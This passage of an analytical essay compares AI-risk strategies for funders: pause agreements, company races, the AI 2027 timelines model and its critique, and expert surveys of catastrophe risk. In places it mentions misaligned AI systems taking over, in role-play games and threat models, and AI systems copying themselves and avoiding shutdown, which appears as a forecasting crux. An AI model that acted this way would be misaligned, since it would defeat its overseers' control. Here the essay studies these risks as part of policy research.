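His group's role-playing exercises illustrate the danger of restraining AI development without making progress on alignment. In about ten of roughly a hundred games, the players started from an informal US–China agreement to attempt something like Plan A. These games went better on average than those that started with a race. But in roughly two of the games that started from an agreement, the players limited compute without making research public, and alignment research advanced little. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. The games are weak evidence about the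 size of the risk, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are misaligned.

Supporters of a full pause think Plan A isn't cautious enough. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi says the most persuasive version of their objection is that the plan would prevent disaster in too few possible futures, so it reduces risk too little compared with the race. He replies that slower would be better if people could achieve it. The dispute therefore depends on probabilities, because a shutdown can be much safer than Plan A and still be the worse goal if it is far less likely to happen.

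MIRI reaches its preference for a halt without such numbers. Of the four worlds it compares, it finds the risk acceptable only in the one where governments build an off switch and later use it together. It rejects a national project that gives the US government sole control over AI development worldwide, a light-touch world with about as little regulation as today, and a world where countries slow one another down through sabotage. Judging whether each world's risk is acceptable differs from adding up expected risks. If research lowered the risk in the light-touch world from 75 to 45 percent, MIRI would probably still find that world unacceptable, but the reduction would save a great many lives in expectation.

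A funder can still include MIRI's view in this calculation. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with a halt and 95 percent in each of the other three worlds. Moving one percentage point of probability to the halt then lowers the total risk by 0.85 points, while moving probability among the other three doesn't change it. If there is a 20 percent chance that governments will eventually want a halt, and building the off switch in advance raises their chance of achieving one from 30 to 60 percent, then building it adds 6 points to the probability of a halt. That lowers the total risk by 5.1 points, even though governments will probably never use the switch.

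MIRI's ranking is enough to choose a goal, but not to divide a budget between that goal and safety work in the other scenarios. Lifland's table can be used to divide the budget, although its numbers are guesses too. MIRI's advice follows most clearly if technical work can do almost nothing to lower the risk without a halt.

### How long can a mutual pause hold?

The chance of a lasting agreement depends on whether each side can catch the other cheating in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly continues development while the other pauses gets 3.2. If the other country discovers this in time, it resumes development and both get 1.

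Cheating doesn't pay if the chance q of timely discovery satisfies

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

so q must be at least 32 percent. The amount of monitoring this takes depends on how long the cheating rival needs to catch up with the paused leader. If it needs 12 months, inspectors have to work well enough to discover a violation after about 31 months on average. If it needs six, they have to be twice as quick. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. With Gan's costs, the agreement can hold only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

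The time a cheating rival needs to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, so the agreement stops being sustainable after month 18.9. It could last until month 25.5 if the rival also matched the leader's safety research, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even at the start.

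In Gan's model, a mutual pause is valuable mainly because it can last longer than a unilateral one. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the global risk from 80 to 27 percent, barely better than the 29 percent that the leader can achieve by pausing alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, and a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. If the danger continues until the rival has also completed takeoff, however, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

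Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence on how much each country values controlling AI. The deadline also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the simulation, a cheating rival overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes takeoff first. The rival therefore gains little by cheating if only finishing first matters.

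Plan A's second pause lasts five years, far longer than any of Gan's limits, but Alexander reports an estimate that a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's rival secretly runs its whole AI programme, whereas Alexander assumes that inspectors have found 98.5 percent of the chips and the cheater has only the rest. If inspectors can find nearly all the chips, Plan A's pause could outlast Gan's limits.

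Developing monitoring equipment is therefore technical work with political benefits. In *AI 2040*'s versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. Equipment that both sides trusted could make an agreement more likely and help it last longer. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

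### When companies race

A common rule makes companies much more willing to accept delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates that companies under such a rule will accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, arises because a month's lead improves a company's chance of winning the market. The rest arises because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

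| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no commercial reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

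These results can't prove that commercial rivalry causes most of the danger, because Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that three racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. Rivalry's share of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the reward for speed before making any other change closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it when the companies already count all the danger they cause closes only 39 percent.

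The model does help distinguish between kinds of agreement. In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan finds that such an accord would not slow the race, since each company would gain as much as before from going faster. Publishing all research immediately, as in Plan A, would slow companies to the pace set by the common rule because none could get ahead. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the research.

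Racing companies also undo some of the benefit of technical work. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their original pace. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. If companies in *AI 2040*'s race reacted the same way, research that would otherwise remove one point of risk from the race would reduce total risk by about 0.29 points instead of 0.38. A binding limit on speed would preserve the full benefit because companies couldn't speed up in response.

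## Which inputs change the recommendation?

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Many inputs can change a lot without affecting which project ranks higher, so a funder doesn't need every number to be right. The inputs that matter most to a funder are those that can reverse the ranking of two projects. A question whose answer would change someone's conclusion is called a *crux*.

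### Advocacy against research

The 12-month pause in the earlier example lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 48 percent if safety productivity is 0.083 a month, but only to 64 percent if productivity is half that. Suppose a foundation can fund either a campaign that would make this pause 20 percentage points more likely or a research programme that would cut the hazard of full-speed development by 10 percent.

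The campaign is the better choice at the higher safety productivity, and the research is better at the lower one. The campaign removes 0.2 × (75 − 48.5) = 5.3 percentage points of risk at the higher productivity and 0.2 × (75 − 64.3) = 2.1 points at the lower. The research lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.248, which reduces the risk by 3.7 points, from 75 to 71.3 percent. The two projects are equally good at a safety productivity of about 0.062 a month.

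These results depend on the following assumptions:

- No pause happens without the campaign.
- Everyone obeys the pause, which works as in the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.02 a month at its start and no later loss of safety knowledge.
- The research finishes before the dangerous period, and it cuts the hazard by 10 percent at either safety productivity.
- The full-speed risk is 75 percent at either productivity.
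- The projects cost the same, and neither can backfire.
- The foundation cares only about the risk of catastrophe, and not about benefits that a pause would postpone.

Both effects are far larger than $10 million could buy. At Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point, removing 3.7 percentage points of risk would cost about $10 billion.

The assumption that no pause would otherwise happen favours research. If a pause already had a 50 percent chance, the research would apply to a smaller hazard half the time. At the higher productivity, it would remove 3.2 points of risk instead of 3.7. The campaign would still remove 5.3 if it could add 20 percentage points to the chance of a pause.

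### The value of finding out

Suppose the foundation thinks the two productivities are equally likely. The campaign then removes (5.3 + 2.1)/2, or about 3.7 points on average, the same as the research. If the foundation could learn the true productivity before choosing, it would fund the campaign in one case and the research in the other, and remove (5.3 + 3.7)/2, or about 4.5 points on average. The difference of 0.8 points, about a fifth of what either project removes on average, is the *value of information*.

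Information is worth this much only because the foundation starts out undecided. If it were already 90 percent sure of the higher productivity, it would choose the campaign anyway, and certainty would add only 0.16 points. Real studies are also fallible. If the foundation initially considered the two productivities equally likely, a study that identified the right one 80 percent of the time would add about 0.5 points. The study would add nothing if its results came after the foundation had spent its money.

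### Three kinds of test

A *one-at-a-time test* changes a single input and leaves the others alone. Starting from the higher safety productivity, where the campaign leads, the ranking reverses at these values:

| Input | Starting value | Research becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Safety productivity, per month | 0.083 | below 0.062 |
| Probability that the campaign adds | 20 points | below 14 points |
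| Hazard that the research removes | 10% | above 14% |
| Hazard at the start of the pause, per month | 0.02 | above 0.042 |
| Full-speed risk | 75% | at no value from 10 to 99% |

The last row assumes that the danger during the pause is proportional to the full-speed hazard. If so, two funders who agree about everything else should choose the same project, even if one puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 99 percent. The probability of catastrophe therefore isn't a crux in this example, although it gets most of the attention in public debate.

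Testing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the recommendation. The campaign stays ahead if safety productivity is 0.07 or if the campaign adds only 16 points of probability, but with both changes it removes 3.5 points and falls behind.

A *Monte Carlo run*, like Jones's simulations of the best safety budget, varies all the uncertain inputs together, but its output is easy to misinterpret. Suppose the two productivities are equally likely, and the campaign is equally likely to add 10 or 30 points of probability. The campaign then removes 2.7, 8.0, 1.1 or 3.2 points. It removes more than the research in only one of the four cases, but the margin there is wide enough to bring its average to 3.7 points. Counting the cases in which each option removes more would therefore wrongly favour the research.

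Monte Carlo runs can also give wrong results when the modeller draws related inputs separately, as Froolow did with survey answers. In the example, safety productivity might be low because alignment research is hard in general, in which case the foundation's own research programme would probably achieve less too. If it cut the hazard by 5 percent instead of 10, it would remove 1.8 points, less than the campaign's 2.1. The campaign would then be better at both levels of productivity, and the foundation would gain nothing by finding out which was true.

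A *structural test* changes the equations. The pause formula, for example, assumes that all the new safety knowledge carries over to later systems. If only half of it does, the campaign removes 2.4 points even at the higher productivity, and research is better.

Gan tested the rules for slowing AI development under ten versions of how safety research works. In each version, Gan adjusted the rules that slow development to use a 12-month delay and kept the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The table gives the change in risk, in percentage points, for three rules in six of the versions.

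| Version | Pause, with research compute moved to safety | Risk ceiling | More safety research, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −55 | −10 | −29 |
| Half of safety knowledge is lost during takeoff | −42 | +2 | −21 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −49 | +24 | −28 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | −55 | −65 | −36 |
| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | −68 | −74 | −44 |
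| Danger continues after takeoff | −56 | −52 | −33 |

The pause lowers the risk in all ten versions, by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling can be the best or the worst of these rules. It does well if late safety research is especially productive, and badly if that research also makes AI systems more capable. Someone who can't tell which version is right has a good reason to prefer the pause.

Gan also tried a fixed division of compute, with about 8 percent for capability research, 50 percent for safety and 42 percent for customers. This division lowered the risk in every version and never delayed development by more than 11.5 months. Customers lost at most 5 percent of services over five years, but up to 45 percent over the first two years.

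Structural tests cover only the structures someone has thought of, and they don't show how likely each one is. Versions of the same model also share any errors in the parts that weren't varied.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive show how much a model's structure can matter. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

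The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long people take to complete software tasks. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 80 percent. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. Its two main forecasters chose very different horizons for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, and his colleague chose 1.5 months.

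Each forecaster gave roughly 40 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. After t months, the horizon is

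15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at t = 45.

Superexponential growth almost removes the disagreement between the forecasters. Counting 167 working hours to a month, a horizon of 1.5 months is 10 doublings away and a horizon of 10 years is about 16. These take 45 and 73 months with exponential growth. With superexponential growth they take 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold difference in the required horizon changes the date by less than eight months.

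In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) pointed out the strange result that the curve would reach the required horizon before the end of 2029 even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and the requirement were a trillion years. The 10 percent figure was one of the most influential inputs, but the forecasters gave no range for it and little reason for choosing it.

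Titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both grow faster than exponentially, have three adjustable parameters, and match the data about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, the arrival of the superhuman coder ranges from mid-2026 to never, and the data alone were not enough to determine which curve is right.

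The critique also covered the model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research. This assumption made even the "exponential" case grow faster than exponentially. Applied to past years, it implied that AI had already sped up research far more than one of the forecasters believed.

The forecasters' preferred method in the model, "benchmarks and gaps", had a different problem. It began with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices.

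### The reply and the new model

Lifland replied under the critique, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical results, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. But they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland put the chance above 10 percent even without the superexponential curve, if the other modelling choices were right.

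They also defended using judgement where data was missing, because leaving out an unmeasured factor is also a choice and can make a forecast worse. They found it plausible that doublings get easier for very long tasks, since going from 100 to 1,000 years seems a smaller step than going from one day to ten. They called their model the "least bad" available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

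This defence supports including a superexponential curve, but not giving one version of it so much weight. One user of the code, writing in *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Anyone could do the same, but most people who saw the published graphs would not have known they needed to.

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts with METR's trend and estimates when an "Automated Coder" could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then estimates how quickly AI would get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how quickly it would improve itself once it no longer needed human researchers. In the new model, compute and staff can grow more slowly, and a shortage of compute for experiments can hold research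 back.

With Lifland's middle estimates for every input, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference from the January 2027 date:

- *About two years* come from a smaller effect of AI on AI research before the superhuman coder. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug.
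- *About one year* comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- *About one year* comes from treating compute for experiments as a limit on progress.
- *About one year* comes from new estimates of other inputs, including 0.6 years because measured 80 percent horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Slower measured progress on METR's tasks therefore explains only about an eighth of the change. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. This supports titotal's main complaint, that the model's structure had affected the result more than the data had. The superexponential curve was only part of the problem, since switching to the exponential one would have moved the old forecast by just 20 months.

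The choice of curve still matters in the new model. Assuming exponential growth while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing recently, the forecast is 2030. Changing only the curve would therefore make the forecast look more fragile than it is for someone who trusts the recent trend.

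### Forecasts and advice in 2026

The forecasts soon shortened again. On April 2, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had updated its measurements, and new models were still improving at the fast pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

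Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A better measurement of the trend could not have settled whether to make the change, because it was a judgement about what the measurements mean.

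In an August 16 update, the AI Futures Project added two kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo had wanted uplift data since December. He feared that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, since longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people. Using several trends is a sensible response to titotal's critique, because different trends are less likely to mislead in the same way. On November 10, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

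The group's policy advice did not reverse when its forecasts did. After the April update, the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July and its proposals for US regulation in August. In November, it added proposals for companies to disclose how they use compute and to move some of it away from capability research. All of these aim to slow or schedule AI development. The newer proposals need less international agreement, which makes sense if time is short. In *AI 2040*, the US president doesn't choose a plan until 2029, which would be too late if AI had taken over AI research in 2027.

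It is hard to tell how much the forecasts caused this shift, because the Hugging Face break-in and the AI employees' letter came in the same months. The group also published no major policy proposal between the longer forecast of December and the shorter one of April, so it never had to adapt its advice to the longer timelines. The August proposals tie strong restrictions to a level of capability rather than a date.

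Timelines can still change what a funder should do. In the small model, research beats the campaign 3.7 points to 2.1 at the lower safety productivity, but only if it finishes in time. If a slow research programme has less than a 57 percent chance of finishing before takeoff, the campaign is better. However, a short timeline also gives campaigners less time to persuade a government. If the short timeline reduces both projects' chances in the same proportion, the ranking stays the same.

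### Inputs that reverse published conclusions

How long takeoff lasts can matter separately from when it begins. In Gan's model, if half of safety knowledge is lost during takeoff, the best time for a 12-month pause is month 2 of an 18-month takeoff, or month 21 of a 36-month one. In the longer takeoff, waiting until month 21 lowers the risk by only about one percentage point more than pausing at once. If safety research also becomes three times as productive during takeoff, waiting until month 26 lowers it by about six points more.

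The table lists inputs that reverse a conclusion in the published models or in calculations from their figures. Some reverse a choice between two policies, and others reverse a choice between acting now and waiting.

| Input | Model | At one value | At another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety productivity | Gan, risk ceiling with a 12-month limit on delay | At least 0.69 of the fitted value: both promises can hold | Below 0.57: no policy keeps both |
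| Safety productivity | Bostrom, 50% launch risk | Research removes no risk: launch at once | Research removes 10% a year: wait 9 years |
| Takeoff length | Gan, half of safety knowledge lost | 18 months: pause early | 36 months: pause late |
| Political feasibility | *AI 2040*, with Lifland's risks and a 5% risk under a lasting halt | Halt more than 67% likely to last: prefer a halt | Less likely to last: prefer Plan A |
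| Value placed on the future | Launch-date formula, 20% risk falling by 10% a year | Only people now alive count: wait 8 months | Future generations count equally, with a 0.1% background risk: wait 29 years |
| Value placed on the future | Jones's safety budget, 1% risk, with ten years of spending counted in full | Only people now alive count: spend nothing | A future population of today's size also counts: spend about 5% of GDP |
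| Alignment difficulty | Bostrom, research removes 1% of the risk a year | 20% launch risk: launch at once | 95% launch risk: wait 31 years |
| Alignment difficulty | *AI 2040*, value of making a plan one point more likely | About 70% takeover risk under Plan C (Kokotajlo): Plan A is worth at least three times as much as Plan C | About 20% (Greenblatt): Plan C is worth about as much as Plan A, or more |

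## Do different numbers explain different strategies?

Surveys, forecasting experiments and the organizations' own statements suggest that people often support different work despite agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, or the same work despite disagreeing on it. Their strategies match their estimates of what would happen under a particular policy better than they match their overall estimates, but even the policy-specific estimates leave much unexplained.

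### Leaders at the 2026 summit

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who gave permission. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half lay between 14 and 50 percent.

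Despite this spread, the respondents largely agreed on where more effort should go. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents also picked up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular choices. Only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21 percent would have picked each field.

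The question was about where *more* resources should go, so the 85 percent who didn't choose technical research may still think it is useful. One respondent said they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected. Someone who considers technical research vital but already well funded could reasonably leave it out.

Respondents disagreed about whether to spend more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and people who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates. Urgency may therefore explain the disagreement better than the level of risk does. A more direct test would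 compare priorities by risk estimate, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Respondents also had different events in mind, so two people who both answer 25 percent may fear quite different things. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

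Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organizers had reported the results as what the field's leaders agreed on, after inviting people partly for holding a particular set of views and recommending memos that promoted work on AI-enabled takeover by humans. Kulveit guessed that the invited group represents about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. One of the organizers accepted that the event favoured this group, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

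Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of them were decently represented. Titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model, added that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the survey probably understates the range of timelines too.

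Kulveit also found the question about resources ambiguous. Some respondents may have asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something. The −0.14 for misaligned AI could partly reflect this confusion.

These criticisms make it risky to treat the survey as the opinion of the whole field. They also suggest another explanation for the shared priorities, since people who read and discuss the same memos may come to favour the same work whatever their estimates. The way respondents were selected evidently didn't make their estimates similar.

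### Eight times the risk, the same priority

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a larger comparison in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert at 3 percent, about eight times as high.

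Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among different threats and when they assigned 100 new researchers. The only exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear risk than to AI when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending.

The two groups could agree on priorities because a funder dividing a fixed sum needs to know how the threats compare. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though they considered both unlikely. They also thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Hadshar suggests they still favoured spending the extra money on AI risk because they saw it as underfunded.

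In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), neither group changed the other's estimates much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Why the estimates stay apart

In April and May 2023, the institute tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts.

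During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned experts' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said that the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain the gap well.

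The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. Learning the answer to one of the best would close the gap by only about 5 percent on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated, while the concerned experts would be reassured if years of progress didn't produce them. AI's often-discussed near-term economic effects were a weak crux.

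A question can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides expect different answers. Suppose an expert who puts the risk at 20 percent would move to 24 percent after a "yes" and to 8 percent after a "no", and thinks a "yes" 75 percent likely. A sceptic at 0.12 percent would move to 0.3 percent after a "yes" and to 0.06 percent after a "no", and thinks a "yes" 25 percent likely. If the true chance of a "yes" is 50 percent, the expert will end up at 16 percent on average, and the gap will shrink by about four points. If both sides had given a "yes" the same, correct probability, the average gap wouldn't change. The real cruxes are weak, which suggests that the two sides expect similar things by 2030, or that neither would change its mind much whatever happened.

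The sceptics' and concerned experts' longer-run expectations were closer in some ways. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned experts a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. But the median concerned expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

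The timing of the danger can matter more to strategy than its eventual size. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk between the 2023 study and 2100 would be about 2.3 percent, and waiting ten years for better evidence would add only about 0.3 percentage points. A sceptic could therefore agree that AI is a grave threat but prefer decades of research to an emergency halt. This is an inference, because the participants forecast events and did not choose policies.

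Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their own estimates. People may therefore take both their estimates and their strategies from those around them, instead of deriving one from the other.

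### What the later forecasts add

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and superforecasters 2.3 percent. But across the answered questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with people's estimates of long-term risk. Their record so far therefore gives a funder little reason to trust one group's estimates of long-term risk over the other's.

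In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the panel's experts gave a 35 percent chance, and its superforecasters 34 percent, that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity. Superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts over the previous nine months.

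The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's next survey, in which the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance, and the median expert 62 percent, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. This doesn't show that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration now agree. The panel draws its experts from across science, industry, policy and economics, and agreement on disasters of this size needn't extend to extinction.

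In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. People who disagree about the total risk can therefore agree that a slowdown would reduce it. The fivefold difference may overstate the effect of a law that slows AI, though, because worlds with rapid progress may be more dangerous for other reasons too.

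### Risk that research could remove

Beliefs about control are closely connected with how soon people want powerful AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs: that AI is a controllable tool, and that it is an agent that people might be unable to control. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while people who never wanted AGI gave it an average of 1.8.

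The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Overall, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. Field concludes that advocates should explain the basic concepts first. This may help, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. About 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied. The sample is especially weak evidence about safety researchers, because only about ten took part and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

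Believing that AGI is far away may not rule out concern about catastrophic risks. In the survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both.

An older survey separates the total danger from the part that technical research could remove. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. The first was how likely the future is to be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was how likely it is to be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent. One respondent answered about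 2 percent to both, and another answered 98 and 96.

The gap between a person's two answers is more informative about strategy than either answer alone. One respondent gave 20 percent for the first question and 90 for the second, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 50 percent for both. The first respondent is much more pessimistic overall but attributes only 20 points of risk to a lack of research, while the second attributes 50. The first therefore has less reason to fund technical research on its own. Neither answer measures the value of the next grant, because Bensinger asked people to imagine an enormous effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years.

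Even insiders can misjudge their colleagues' estimates. In 2017, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organizations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like the first question. Of the 19 respondents who fit that description, 11 (58 percent) gave an answer above 10 percent.

McLean (2024) found similar divisions over tactics in interviews with 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held in 2023 and early 2024. Takeover by misaligned AI was their most common account of how a catastrophe might happen, but they disagreed about what the field had done wrong. Some thought it had relied too much on theory, and others thought it had been wrong to campaign for an unhelpful pause. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out one side of that argument.

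### The organizations compared

MIRI and PauseAI recommend much the same policy but start from different estimates. MIRI expects extinction if companies build superintelligence with present methods. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* implies that the organization's founder, Joep Meindertsma, puts the risk at about 40 percent, since it says the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'".

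Meindertsma's 40 percent estimate already accounts for the possibility that a campaign like PauseAI's will succeed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a pause that prevents catastrophe. The 40 percent risk then falls entirely within the other 50 percent, so the risk without such a pause is 80 percent. Two campaigners can therefore agree on how dangerous unrestrained development is and still report very different totals, because one is more hopeful about politics.

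Neither organization thinks its case depends on a high estimate. PauseAI tells readers that they probably don't want companies to gamble with their future "however high your p(doom) is". MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, since governments strictly regulate far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power.

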